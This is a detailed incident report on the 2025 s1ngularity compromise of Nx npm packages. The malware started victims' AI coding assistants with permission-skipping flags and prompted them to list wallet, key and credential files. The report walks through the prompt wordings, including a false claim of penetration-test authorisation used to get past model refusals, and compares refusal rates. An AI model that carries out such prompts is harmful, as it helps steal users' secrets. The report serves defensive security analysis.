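# The s1ngularity malware's use of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q to search for secrets

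## What happened to Nx in August 2025?

Nx is an open-source tool for building, testing and releasing JavaScript and TypeScript code, used especially in repositories that hold many related projects. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. These versions contained malware that stole tokens and other secrets, uploaded them to a public repository it created in the victim's GitHub account, and added a shutdown command to the victim's shell startup files. The malware also ran any AI coding assistants it found on the machine and prompted them to list files likely to hold wallets, keys and passwords. Security researchers call the attack "s1ngularity", after the name the malware gave the repositories it created.

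### Packages, tokens and assistants

npm is also the name of the program that fetches packages from the registry. A JavaScript project usually depends on many packages, each of which depends on others, and one "npm install" command brings in the lot. A package can include a post-install script, which is code that npm runs automatically as part of the installation; the manual page npm's *scripts* lists "postinstall" among the steps of an ordinary install. So a developer who installs a package has already run its author's code, before using the package for anything. In the poisoned Nx releases the post-install script was a file called telemetry.js, a name that suggests routine usage statistics.

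A token is a string that lets a program act as a user on a service such as GitHub or npm without a password. Developers' machines tend to hold several, and they are often easy to access. Hsu (2026) notes in *Postmortem*, an account of a later attack on Nx, that GitHub's command-line tool stores its token where any program running as the same user can access it.

In this report, an AI coding assistant is a command-line program that lets a language model read files and run commands on the user's machine. The malware looked for three of them: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. Three separate barriers can stop such an assistant from carrying out a request, but the distinction is often missing from reports of the attack.

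An approval prompt is a request for the user's permission before an assistant runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we approach security*, the Claude Code documentation from about two months after the attack, describes the program as read-only by default, with permission required to edit files or execute shell commands. Starting the assistant with a permissive flag turns these prompts off.

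A refusal comes from the model itself. No setting turns it on, and the model may refuse a request in one run and carry it out in another. Approval prompts come from the software around the model, and Anthropic's current documentation describes permission rules as "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". A permissive flag therefore turns off the approval prompts, but the model can still refuse.

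A workspace limit is a rule in the assistant's software that confines it to the project folder, though how much it confines the assistant varies. According to Claude Code's documentation from October 2025, the program can write only in the folder where it was started, but it can read outside that folder. The user can lift the write restriction by giving explicit permission, so the workspace limit partly overlaps with the approval prompt.

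### From a pull request title to an npm token

The attackers got in through Nx's GitHub repository. OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025) reproduces the Nx team's security advisory, whose timeline begins at 20:31 UTC on 21 August (converted from US Eastern time). That was when the team merged a new GitHub Actions workflow, a script that GitHub runs on its servers when something happens in a repository. This one ran whenever someone proposed a change to the code (a pull request) and checked that its title followed the project's format.

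The workflow had two faults. It pasted the pull request's title into a shell command, so a command in the title would run. It also used a trigger that runs with the Nx repository's permissions even when a stranger opens the pull request. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package Security* (2025) estimates that Claude Code generated the flawed workflow. Houwing (2025), in *GitHub Actions learnings from the recent nx hack*, thought the same because of a "Generated with Claude Code" line. That line suggests Claude Code generated the workflow but does not show how much of the code a person wrote or checked.

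About six hours after the merge, the security researcher Adnan Khan pointed out the flaw on X. The team saw the post the next day and removed the workflow from the main branch at 19:45 on 22 August, less than 24 hours after the merge. By then they understood that an outsider could run code in the workflow, but they did not see how that could expose a secret, since the workflow had no access to any.

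The removal was also incomplete. GitHub runs the copy of this kind of workflow in the branch a pull request targets, and older branches still had the vulnerable copy, so an attacker only had to open a pull request against one of them. Even after the attack, GitHub Security Lab (2025) found the vulnerable file in two branches.

The theft itself took about 20 minutes on the evening of 24 August. Juri Strumpflohner of Nx reconstructs it in the company's postmortem, *S1ngularity* (2025):

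1. The attackers opened a pull request whose title contained shell commands, and the workflow executed them.
2. The commands extracted the workflow's temporary GitHub token. That token could write to the repository, because Nx still had an old default setting. GitHub had made the default read-only in February 2023, but only for new repositories.
3. With the token, the attackers created a branch containing an altered script and started Nx's publishing workflow on it. Nx had left manual starts enabled for that workflow, which also allowed a program to start it.
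4. The publishing workflow did have access to the npm token, and the altered script sent the token to an outside address.
5. The attackers deleted the branches and workflow runs they had used.

No poisoned packages reached npm that day. The Nx team did not learn of the malicious commit until the afternoon of 27 August, after the poisoned packages had been published and removed.

### Four hours on the registry

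Two days later, the attackers used the stolen token to publish 19 malicious versions of eight packages in just over two hours. The packages were nx itself and seven companions, mostly plugins. The attackers published the first malicious versions of all eight at 22:32 UTC on 26 August. Seven minutes later they published another version of five of them on the older 20.x release line, so that projects on either line were exposed. Over the next two hours they added six more versions of nx alone. The last two went up at 00:37 on 27 August, seven minutes after a user had opened a GitHub issue warning the Nx team.

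Recent genuine releases of Nx carried provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. The malicious ones had none because the attackers published them directly with the stolen token. The missing provenance later helped Nx establish that its own release pipeline had not produced them, but npm still installs packages without provenance.

Accounts of the attack disagree about how long it lasted, mostly because they stop the clock at different events.

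| Event (27 August, UTC) | Time | Since first release |
|---|---|---|
| npm removes the malicious versions of nx and most companion packages | 02:44 | 4 h 12 min |
| An owner of the Nx organisation revokes the compromised account's access | 03:52 | 5 h 20 min |
| GitHub starts making the repositories of stolen data private | 09:05 | 10 h 33 min |
| npm removes the last two companion packages | 10:20 | 11 h 48 min |

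The often repeated "5 hours and 20 minutes" comes from Kurmi (2025), *s1ngularity*, an early analysis for the security company StepSecurity, where it is the length of the "attack window" that ended when account access was revoked. Snyk then gave it as the time the packages were live before removal, which is wrong for nx. Nobody could download a malicious nx from npm after 02:44, so Strumpflohner's figure of four hours is right for the main package. The two packages removed later, @nx/key and @nx/enterprise-cloud, had far fewer downloads, at 105,000 and 7,000 a week against 5.7 million for nx, according to McCarty (2025), *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*.

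Infections continued after npm removed the malicious packages, because copies remained in local caches and on machines that had already downloaded them. The security company GitGuardian (2025) found secrets in repositories dating from as late as the afternoon of 27 August, hours after npm had removed the last package.

Nx has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Its build system now publishes releases to npm through a direct, authenticated link, and a person has to approve each release.

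### How the malware reached people who did not use Nx

Some victims told the Nx team that none of their projects used Nx. But they had Nx Console, an extension for the code editor VS Code. When the editor opened, the extension checked for the current version of Nx by installing the latest nx package and reading its version number. Installing the package ran its post-install script. The latest version was malicious between 22:37 and 02:44 UTC, so just opening the editor during those hours could be enough to run the malware.

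Kurmi lists versions 18.63 to 18.65 of the extension as affected. Nx removed the check in version 18.66.0, released at 12:33 UTC on 27 August. The equivalent extension for JetBrains editors was not affected. The cloud security company Wiz wrote in its first report, *s1ngularity* (2025), that the malware often reached developers' machines through the affected extension, though it also turned up in automated build pipelines.

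The Nx Console extension contained no malicious code in August 2025. Attackers published a malicious version of it in May 2026, in a separate incident that Hsu's postmortem covers.

### Victims and secrets

Wiz and GitGuardian both measured the leak using the public repositories that the malware created. Wiz's follow-up, *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, reports that over 1,700 users had secrets leaked publicly, including over 2,000 unique, verified secrets. GitGuardian found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 repositories, and it counts each repository as one compromised system. This is slightly imprecise, since Wiz found that some users had several repositories after running the package more than once.

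The two totals for secrets may count different things, although they are similar. GitGuardian found that only about half of its 2,349 secrets were still valid when it tested them, and Wiz does not explain what it means by "verified".

Both counts are also lower bounds on the number of infected machines, because the malware could upload the secrets it collected only where it found a usable GitHub token. On other machines, it may have collected secrets and left them on the disk. Wiz says the number of such machines is unknown.

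GitGuardian also reports that 85% of the infected systems ran macOS. The script quit immediately on Windows, so this figure only compares macOS with Linux victims and is weak evidence of which operating systems Nx users run in general.

### The later waves

GitHub had hidden the leaked repositories by the morning of 27 August, after they had been public for about eight hours, but the tokens inside them still worked. Wiz found that almost 90% of the GitHub tokens were valid on the morning of 28 August and almost 80% on the evening of the 29th. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked the tokens en masse within the next day.

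Attackers used that gap from about 16:00 UTC on 28 August. They logged in with stolen tokens, renamed victims' private repositories to "s1ngularity-repository" plus five random letters, and made them public. Many of these repositories held further credentials.

Counts of this second wave differ widely. Wiz reported over 190 users and organisations and over 3,000 repositories on 28 August, while the wave was still running, and over 400 users and organisations and over 5,500 repositories a day later. Its follow-up reported at least 480 accounts, two thirds of them organisations, and over 6,700 repositories. GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories made public and found 82,901 secrets in 2,399 of them, of which 11,168 were valid. Neither company explains the difference. Kurmi mentions that the attackers also copied organisations' repositories into compromised personal accounts, so the difference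 could partly come from how each company treated copies. On either count, the second wave exposed far more than the malware had collected directly, and GitGuardian found roughly ten times as many valid secrets as in the first wave.

A third and much narrower wave began on the evening of 31 August. According to Wiz, two compromised accounts published over 500 repositories that all belonged to one organisation.

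Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* for the first half of 2026 describes the best-documented case of what a single stolen token could lead to. Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, investigated a breach at an unnamed company where an employee had opened a code editor with the Nx Console extension. The malware tried to use an AI tool on the machine to search for files, then took the employee's GitHub token and posted it publicly. Someone used the token to enter the company's GitHub environment the same day.

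Two days later, a group that Google tracks as UNC6426 searched that environment for more secrets and found the credentials of a service account, an account meant for programs. The company had set up its Amazon Web Services cloud to trust its GitHub workflows, so that they could deploy software without a stored password. UNC6426 used the service account to exploit that trust and obtain a cloud role whose permissions were much broader than its purpose required. Less than 72 hours after the first infection, the group had used this role to create another with full administrator rights.

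UNC6426 then read files in the company's cloud storage, shut down production servers and databases, and decrypted application keys. It also renamed the company's internal repositories in the s1ngularity style and made them public. The company noticed three days after the initial compromise and removed the intruders. The renaming matches the second wave, so UNC6426 may have taken part in that too. Google does not identify UNC6426 as the attackers who poisoned Nx, whom it calls only "an unknown threat group".

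## How did the malware run the AI assistants, and what did it do without them?

The breach at that company started with telemetry.js, the post-install script in the poisoned Nx packages. The attackers made little effort to disguise it. Kurmi and Eriksen both published the whole script, Eriksen in *Popular nx packages compromised on npm*, an analysis for the security company Aikido. Their copies match and contain the prompt from the first malicious releases. Wiz found at least three variants of the script. The variants used the same code to find and start the assistants but gave them different prompts.

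### The script, step by step

telemetry.js began by copying the machine's environment variables. These are settings that a program receives when it starts, and developers often keep passwords and access keys in them. The script also noted the machine's name and operating system. On Windows it then quit, without having sent anything.

On macOS and Linux, the malware checked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q, and ran each one it found, in that order. It gave each the same prompt to search the disk and write the paths of promising files to the inventory file, /tmp/inventory.txt. The assistants ran one at a time for up to 200 seconds each, so this step could take up to ten minutes on a machine with all three. The malware kept up to 200,000 characters of each assistant's output, including error messages.

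Next, the script used gh, GitHub's command-line tool, to look up the user's token, and kept the token only if it began with "gho_" or "ghp_". It then used npm to look up the logged-in user's name and, if it found one, copied .npmrc, npm's settings file, which often contains an npm token.

After that, telemetry.js added a shutdown command to two of the victim's shell startup files. Then it opened the inventory file, checked whether each line was the path of a real file, and copied the contents of each real file listed. Finally, it created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded everything it had collected.

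If an assistant was missing, refused or crashed, or if there was no inventory file to read, the script moved on to the next step. Kurmi also ran one of the later releases, nx 21.7.0, on a monitored GitHub build machine. The monitoring recorded npm starting telemetry.js, telemetry.js starting gh to get the token, and connections to GitHub that a normal installation would not make.

### What the permissive flags switched off

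The malware's telemetry.js script ran the assistants in non-interactive mode, in which the program takes one prompt, prints its answer and exits. The script gave the user no way to type a reply, so nobody could answer approval prompts. It therefore started each assistant with that tool's permissive flag.

For Claude Code, the flag was --dangerously-skip-permissions. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation as of November 2026, it turns off approval prompts and safety checks so that the model's actions run immediately. The flag exists because people get tired of approving commands one at a time. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of approval prompts, but it also calls the flag "unsafe in most situations".

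Even with the flag, rules that block particular actions still apply, and Claude Code still asks before running, or denies, commands that it recognises as deleting the home folder or another critical location. On macOS and Linux, it also refuses to start with the flag from an administrator (root) account. Some of these limits may be newer than the attack, and they would do little to stop an ordinary user's account from searching for file names unless that user had written a rule against it.

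Claude Code also shows a warning the first time somebody uses the flag in an interactive session, and asks them to accept responsibility. According to Anthropic's current documentation, non-interactive runs show no such warning. This may have worked differently in August 2025, because Wiz lists the flag "requiring approval" among the common problems it saw with Claude Code on victims' machines.

The default has changed since then. Interactive sessions now normally start in a mode where a second model, instead of the user, reviews the assistant's actions. Starting Claude Code with --dangerously-skip-permissions also overrides this default.

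The malware ran Gemini CLI with the flag --yolo, which "automatically approves all tool calls", according to Google's *Gemini CLI Configuration* as it stood in October 2025. A tool call is an instruction from the model to the program, such as to read a file or run a command. Google's *Core concepts* describes the mode as "High risk, high speed".

Gemini CLI's --yolo flag does not remove its workspace limit. According to Google's *File system tools reference*, the tools for listing and reading files work only inside the current folder or the workspace root. Wiz found that this limit stopped almost a quarter of Gemini runs. The folder often seems to have been Nx's own package folder, which held nothing worth stealing.

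Google's documentation also says that --yolo turns on a sandbox by default, limiting what commands can access. It is unclear how much this hindered the malware. Most known victims used macOS, where Gemini CLI's default sandbox profile let commands write only to the project folder and a few others but still let them read files elsewhere. Wiz does not mention any run that a sandbox stopped.

Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* still described both the flag and the sandbox this way in August 2026. TechRadar's *Google is making Gemini CLI users switch to its new Antigravity 2.0* reported that Gemini CLI would stop serving consumer accounts on 18 June 2026 and that Antigravity CLI would replace it. Companies with a Standard or Enterprise subscription kept their access, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*.

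Amazon Q's flag was --trust-all-tools. AWS's *Built-in Tools* lists what those tools could do, including running shell commands and reading and writing files. The malware combined this flag with another that selects non-interactive mode. It needed both because, without --trust-all-tools, a non-interactive run fails if it has to ask permission to use a tool, according to the program's help text quoted in jsamuel1's *Update script for latest q cli releases*.

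AWS has since replaced Amazon Q's command-line program with Kiro CLI, which kept the flag. According to Kiro's *Managing tool permissions*, updated in May 2026, users of the terminal interface must acknowledge a warning before the flag gives the assistant access. Without the flag, Kiro reads files in the current folder freely but asks for permission before reading anything outside that folder.

The warnings in Claude Code and Kiro are for a person deciding whether to take a risk. In the Nx attack, users did not get to decide, because a script running without their knowledge accepted the risk for them.

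Snyk wrote that the malware used these flags "to bypass guardrails", which is only partly right. The models could still refuse, and some did.

### What the assistants did and what ordinary code did

The assistants only produced a list of file paths. The malware's script, telemetry.js, then opened and copied the files itself with a few lines of ordinary code. The assistants ran under the same user account as the script, so the script could on its own have opened any file they could reach.

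| What the malware took | How it got it | Did it need an assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Read them directly | No |
| GitHub token | Asked the gh tool | No |
| npm username and settings file, often with a token | Asked npm, then copied the file | No |
| Other files on the disk | Copied every file in the assistant's list | Yes, to list them |

telemetry.js has no code of its own for finding SSH keys, which developers use to log in to other computers. It also has none for finding cryptocurrency wallets or .env files, where projects often keep their passwords. The script could copy these only if an assistant had first written their paths to the inventory file. Early reports by Kurmi and Snyk both list SSH keys among the malware's targets, alongside GitHub and npm tokens, but a victim without a working assistant could still lose tokens and environment variables and would not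 lose an SSH key stored in a file.

Protections inside the assistants covered only part of the theft. For example, according to Google's August 2026 documentation, Gemini CLI hides likely secrets in environment variables from the commands it runs. That would not have helped, because telemetry.js read the variables before it started any assistant.

The script saved the contents of each listed file but not its name or location, so whoever downloaded the data got unlabelled files unless the assistant had repeated the paths in its printed reply.

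### The upload and the machines it missed

The script used the victim's GitHub token to create the public repository and put a single file, results.b64, in it. The file contained the environment variables, tokens, copied files, a record of which assistants were present, and everything the assistants had printed.

The attackers had used a different method two days earlier, when they sent Nx's npm token to webhook.site, a service that records whatever anyone sends to it. Wiz points out that this service limits anonymous users to 100 records, too few for an attack on thousands of machines. Wiz believes the attackers chose GitHub to protect themselves, since they did not have to set up servers that investigators could trace. But anyone who found a repository could download the victims' secrets from it.

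This method is also why the victim counts are lower bounds. If gh was missing, was not logged in, or returned a token with a different prefix, the script had no token to upload with and ended without sending anything.

The published script kept the stolen data in memory, which the system clears when a program ends, and the file it left behind held only paths. This does not fit Wiz's suggestion that the malware may have left secrets on the disk of such machines. Another variant might have done so, but Wiz does not describe one.

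These machines can still carry traces of the attack. In an advisory that OSV reproduces, the Nx team tells users to look for the inventory file and treat its presence as proof of infection. A machine without the file may still have been infected, because the file exists only where an assistant followed the prompt. The shutdown lines are a better sign, since the script tried to add them on every macOS and Linux machine where it reached that step. Semgrep's *Security Alert* also suggests checking npm's logs for telemetry.js and Claude Code's saved sessions for the malicious prompt.

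The upload included the assistants' replies, so researchers could later read how each model had answered and count refusals. Such exchanges normally stay between the user and the AI company. But the replies come only from victims who had gh installed and were logged in to it, and these victims may differ from others in which assistants they had and how they had set them up.

The malware encoded the upload in base64, a way of writing any data as plain text that anybody can reverse without a key. Reports differ on how many times it encoded the data. Eriksen says twice, Snyk and SafeDep's *nx Build System Compromised Targeting Linux and MacOS developers* say three times, and Wiz reports both in its threat database.

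Evidence in Kurmi's article can reconcile most of this. The script encodes the data three times, but Kurmi's command for reading a stored results.b64 decodes it only twice. One layer must have been removed during the upload, probably because GitHub's upload interface expects base64 files and decodes them once before storing them. "Triple" would then describe the code, and "double" the file that victims found in their accounts.

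### The shutdown lines

Before it read the inventory file, telemetry.js added the line "sudo shutdown -h 0" to the end of .bashrc and .zshrc, creating either file if it did not exist. Two common shells, bash and zsh, run the commands in these files whenever the user opens a terminal. This step did not depend on the assistants, so it also ran on machines that had none and on machines where the model had refused.

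The "shutdown" part of the line turns the machine off without delay. "Sudo" runs that command with administrator rights and normally asks for the user's password first. Several companies didn't mention the password prompt. Snyk wrote that new shells would "shut down immediately", and Wiz's threat database describes system shutdowns whenever the user opened a terminal.

The Nx advisory specifies that the user would first see a request for the system password, and that the machine would shut down only if they entered it. The Hacker News' *malicious nx packages in s1ngularity* (2025) quotes the Nx team saying the same. SafeDep also describes a shutdown at every new shell, but adds that the risk is greatest where sudo is set up to work without a password. On such a machine, the user would not see the unexpected password request that would otherwise be the first sign of trouble.

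The line did not restart telemetry.js or steal anything more, and it is not clear why the attackers added it. Kurmi discusses it under "Persistence and Sabotage", though persistence usually means that malware arranges to run again later.

Wiz calls the command an attempted lockout. That is plausible for developers, who do much of their work in a terminal and would trigger the command each time they opened one. But the lockout was weak, because a user could cancel the password request or delete the line with any text editor.

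Snyk suggests that the attackers may have added the shutdown command to conceal the attack and cause further disruption. Many systems empty the /tmp folder when they restart, which would delete the inventory file and so help with concealment. But a restart would not remove the added lines or the public repository, and an unexpected password request gives the user a reason to investigate. Eriksen thinks the shutdown command may even have helped people notice the attack sooner.

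The simplest explanation is that the attackers wanted to cause disruption, since the line would do that. But disruption gained them no secrets, and it could have cut short the hours they had left to collect them. Neither Wiz nor Snyk offers evidence of motive beyond the code.

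## What did the prompts ask for, and how often did the assistants comply?

In about two hours, the attackers published four differently worded prompts asking the assistants to list files worth stealing. GitGuardian found that only about a quarter of the machines with an assistant produced a list, and Wiz found few working secrets in the files that the malware copied.

### Four wordings in two hours

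The first malicious releases, at 22:32 UTC on 26 August, contained a prompt that told the assistant to search the user's home folder, some application data folders and parts of the system, and to write down the path of every file whose name matched a list of patterns. Most of the patterns point to cryptocurrency wallets, and Kurmi highlights MetaMask, Electrum, Ledger, Trezor, Exodus, Phantom and Solflare. The list also covered key files, .env files, a common file name for SSH keys, and browser storage.

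At 23:54 the attackers switched to a prompt in which they told the assistant that it had explicit permission to carry out a penetration test, which is an attack that a system's owner has agreed to in order to find weaknesses. They asked for "potentially interesting" text files of almost any kind, without mentioning wallets, and told the assistant not to open or copy them. That instruction made the request look more harmless, and the attackers didn't need the assistant to copy the files because telemetry.js did that.

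The file-search prompt, published at 00:17, dropped the claim of permission. It described the assistant as a "file-search agent" and asked for configuration and environment files, along with any other plain text. A configuration-file prompt followed twenty minutes later, narrowing the search to logs, backups and settings files and leaving out source code. It also described the assistant as working on Linux, although most known victims used macOS.

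Wiz interprets these changes as the attackers tuning their prompt during the attack. The malware uploaded the assistants' replies, so the attackers could have noticed the refusals and reworded the request in response, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

Researchers disagree about how many wordings there were and which releases carried them. Wiz counts at least three and does not include the file-search prompt. McCarty (2025), in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, counts four, after examining 11 of the 19 malicious versions for the security company Safety. For the main nx package, their accounts compare as follows:

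| nx version | Published (UTC) | Prompt according to Wiz | Prompt according to McCarty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.5.0 | 22:32 | Wallet | Wallet |
| 20.9.0 | 22:39 | Wallet | Not examined |
| 20.10.0 | 23:54 | Not listed | Penetration test |
| 21.6.0 | 23:54 | Penetration test | Not examined |
| 20.11.0 | 00:16 | Wallet | Not examined |
| 21.7.0 | 00:17 | Penetration test | File search |
| 21.8.0 | 00:37 | Configuration files | Configuration files |
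| 20.12.0 | 00:37 | Configuration files | Configuration files |

The only direct conflict is over version 21.7.0. There were probably four wordings of the prompt, because Snyk separately published the file-search prompt. Wiz's first report also lists fingerprints of four different copies of telemetry.js, though the copies could differ in something other than the prompt.

If Wiz is right about version 20.11.0, the attackers published the wallet prompt again 22 minutes after first replacing it, which would not fit the steady progression from one prompt to the next that McCarty describes.

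In a passage that The Hacker News quotes, Socket, another security company, says the main nx package searched for wallets and keys, while the companion packages collected any interesting text file. This is hard to reconcile with McCarty's account. McCarty found the wallet prompt in both kinds of package, including in a version of @nx/devkit, which Socket gives as an example of a companion package. McCarty's account is easier to check because it lists each file with its publication time, while the quoted passage has no version numbers.

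### How often the search worked on victims' machines

GitGuardian examined 1,079 compromised systems and reports that 33% had at least one assistant. It also says the malware targeted assistants on 366 systems, or 34%. Only 95 of those 366 systems wrote the inventory file, which is 26% of the targeted systems and about 9% of all the systems examined.

Wiz found an assistant on about half of victims' machines. Most of these had Claude Code, while roughly 15% had Gemini CLI and 5% had Amazon Q. About 15% had two or more assistants and 1% had all three. Wiz does not say whether these percentages are of all victims or only of those with an assistant. If they all use the same base, more than nine in ten machines with an assistant must have had Claude Code, so the results depended mostly on how Claude Code responded.

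It is unclear why Wiz's share is so much higher than GitGuardian's. Both companies worked from the leaked repositories, and telemetry.js recorded which assistants it found, so both should have been reading the same entry. They may have sampled different victims, since GitGuardian's 1,079 systems include only those whose repositories contained a secret it could detect.

Wiz also reports that AI "only exfiltrated data successfully in under a quarter of cases". This is close to GitGuardian's 26%, but the two figures may measure different things. Wiz found copied files in 250 cases, in a sample of over a thousand. If "under a quarter" comes from those numbers, it is a share of all victims, and the search would have produced files on roughly half of the machines with an assistant, about twice GitGuardian's rate.

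### Refusals and other failures

The assistants wrote no inventory file on 271 of the 366 systems that GitGuardian counted. GitGuardian suggests that much of this happened because many assistants refused. Some replied that they would not run commands that looked like credential harvesting.

Refusals probably account for a minority of the failures. Wiz found that Claude refused in almost a quarter of interactions. Amazon Q, which also uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. A quarter of the 366 systems is about 90, or a third of the 271 failures, which leaves around 180 systems that failed for other reasons. This estimate is rough because it applies a rate from one company's sample to another's.

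Wiz lists several other causes. Some Claude accounts had run out of credit, some assistants had missing or faulty login details, and others had problems with their settings for MCP, a protocol that connects assistants to outside tools. Gemini CLI's workspace limit can explain only a small part of the total, because few victims had Gemini CLI. The malware's limit of 200 seconds per assistant may also have cut some searches short, though Wiz does not mention this.

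An assistant could also comply without finding anything useful to the attackers. Wiz found many cases, across all three assistants, where the search covered only Nx's own folder and the malware then uploaded the same 14 or 15 harmless files. These runs produced an inventory file, so GitGuardian's 95 probably include some of them.

A log that Semgrep published from one victim's machine shows Claude Code receiving the wallet prompt at 23:40 UTC on 26 August, in a session that started inside the nx package folder. The folder belonged to npx, an npm tool that can run a package without permanently installing it. The Nx Console extension used npx for its version check, so that check may have caused this infection.

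### What the copied files contained

The 250 cases in Wiz's sample yielded over 20,000 files, an average of about 80 per case. Wiz found fewer than 100 unique valid secrets in them, or less than one per 200 files. Most were keys for AI services, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and LangSmith, or cloud platforms, such as AWS, Azure and Vercel.

If Wiz counted these secrets the same way it counted the over 2,000 in the first wave, the AI search found less than 5% of that total, and ordinary code collected nearly all the rest.

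Although the prompt asked for wallet files, Wiz had seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency data when it published these results in early September 2025. If the malware had taken many wallet files, they would probably have turned up in the leaked repositories. But Wiz did not have every victim's data and could have missed a few.

### McCarty's test of the four prompts

McCarty also ran the prompts in Claude Code and Gemini CLI on a Mac set aside for testing, with the same permissive flags the malware used. The test did not include Amazon Q.

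| Prompt | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet | Refused every time | Worked every time; listed 37,810 files |
| Penetration test | Complied; listed 181,071 files | Found nothing on the first run and about 408,000 files on the second |
| File search | Worked in 2 of 10 runs; one successful run listed 587 files | Failed every time |
| Configuration files | Listed 89 files in every run | Wrote the inventory file in 2 of 5 runs |

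Claude Code refused the prompt that named wallets and private keys but complied with the one presented as part of an authorised test. Both prompts asked for .env files, so the one it accepted could also have exposed secrets. Gemini CLI, by contrast, always carried out the wallet search but was unreliable with the other three prompts.

The large file counts are a poor measure of how much an attacker would have gained. The assistants chose the files, which McCarty describes as having "potential credentials", mostly by name and file type. The penetration-test prompt even asked for README and licence files, which almost every software package includes and which rarely contain secrets.

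Some of McCarty's summary percentages also do not match the runs described in the same article. The summary gives Claude Code a 50% success rate on the configuration-file prompt, although Claude Code listed 89 files every time. It gives Gemini CLI 50% on the same prompt, but Gemini CLI succeeded in two of the five runs described, or 40%. With so few runs, one more success or failure would change most of these rates considerably.

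A bigger problem is that McCarty uses "guardrails" for both refusals and limits on which folders an assistant can access. Only Claude Code's answers to the wallet prompt are clearly refusals. Gemini CLI usually accepted the task, but then either searched only its starting folder, which was empty, or reported that it could not write the inventory file outside that folder.

McCarty also attributes the empty lists that Claude Code returned for the file-search prompt to a folder limit. But the limit Anthropic documents restricts writing, not reading, so the model may have searched too little of the disk.

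### Why the test and the victims' data differ

The replies from victims' machines are less consistent than McCarty's results, which suggest that Claude Code always refuses one prompt and Gemini CLI never does. In *NX Breach*, written for the security company Deepwatch, Nichols examined five victims' uploads and found three refusals. In one, Gemini CLI refused the wallet prompt, which it had carried out every time for McCarty, and warned that the search could expose the user's private financial information. The user would not have seen this warning, because telemetry.js captured the output.

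The other two refusals came from Amazon Q, running a Claude Sonnet model. It refused the wallet prompt, as Claude Code had in McCarty's test, but also refused the penetration-test prompt, on the grounds that it could not verify the claimed permission. Wiz also found that the words "penetration testing" led to refusals. Five uploads are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that McCarty's results did not hold on every machine.

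Some of this is chance, since refusals vary from run to run. The software around the model probably matters too. In its refusal, Amazon Q described its role as helping with "legitimate AWS and development tasks", which suggests its instructions from AWS affected the answer. Victims also had different versions and settings, and some had accounts that did not work.

Wiz also published only one refusal rate for all the prompts combined. If Claude Code refused nearly every wallet prompt and accepted nearly every other one, that rate would depend mainly on how many victims received each prompt. Wiz could probably have separated the results by prompt, because the three payloads it describes gave their repositories different names.

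The starting folder also differed. McCarty thought that on machines infected through the editor extension, Gemini CLI would have searched the developer's own project and probably found any credentials there. But Semgrep's log and the many uploads of harmless Nx files suggest that the assistants often started in Nx's folder.

### Newer models

All these rates describe the models of August and September 2025. There appears to be no published test of the Nx prompts on 2026 models, so it is unclear how often current assistants would refuse them. The closest recent measurements involve other kinds of malicious requests.

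In cybersecurity tests with Claude Code, part of Anthropic's June 2026 evaluation, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. It also refused more legitimate ones.

*MobileCybench* (2026) tested whether assistants could find security flaws in mobile apps and write working attacks on them. Claude Code with the Opus 4.8 model hit at least one refusal in 24 of 96 runs. The refusals came from a block on the provider's side that returned an error message in place of the model's answer. They occurred in 21 of the 52 runs where the attack came from a malicious app, but in only 3 of the 44 where it came from a remote attacker. Four of the 24 affected runs still produced a successful attack.

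In July 2026, Singh, Yang and Chen published IssueTrojanBench, which hides malicious requests in the descriptions of software issues that a developer assigns to an assistant. Vaughan (2026) reports that in 4,176 runs with Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, 66.5% of these requests got past every safeguard. The main defence was the model's refusal, not the software around it. In these tests the malicious text was part of a task from the developer, whereas the Nx malware started the assistant itself and gave it no other task.

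## Was it the first malware of its kind, and did the AI help the attacker?

The Nx malware is the earliest documented case of malware getting AI coding assistants on victims' own machines to carry out its instructions, though other malware had used a language model before it. The assistants found some working secrets, but the attackers could probably have found more with ordinary code.

### The claims of priority

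In the summary of a StepSecurity article dated 27 August 2025, Kurmi calls the attack "the first known case" of attackers using developers' AI assistants in a supply chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust. Later in the article, Kurmi calls it only "one of the first documented cases". Snyk wrote the same day that it was "likely one of the first documented cases" of malware using such assistants to search for and steal data.

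Three other cases from that summer show why the cautious wording is better.

CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency team, reported malware called LameHug on 17 July 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) attributes it to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government. LameHug was disguised as an image generator. In the background, it sent prompts to a model on the hosting platform Hugging Face, requesting Windows commands to collect system information and copy documents, and ran whatever commands the model returned. Google says this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in live operations.

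The compromised Amazon Q extension was closer to the Nx attack. In July 2025 an attacker used a GitHub token with overly broad permissions to add malicious code to version 1.84.0 of Amazon's extension for VS Code. The code was meant to start Amazon Q with the same permissive flag that the Nx malware later used, and with a prompt to delete the user's files and cloud resources. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the code reached users, but a syntax error stopped it from running.

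PromptLock became public on 27 August, the day after the first poisoned Nx releases. It was part of an academic project, according to Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, but at first looked like ransomware that used a language model to write its scripts and compose a personal ransom note.

| Case | Request to the AI | What carried it out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug | Write commands to collect system data and documents | The malware ran the model's commands | Worked in live attacks |
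| Amazon Q extension | Delete files and cloud resources | The victim's own assistant | Failed to run, according to AWS |
| Nx | List files likely to hold secrets | The victim's own assistants | Worked on some machines |
| PromptLock | Write scripts to search, copy and encrypt files | The malware ran the model's scripts | Academic project, not an attack |

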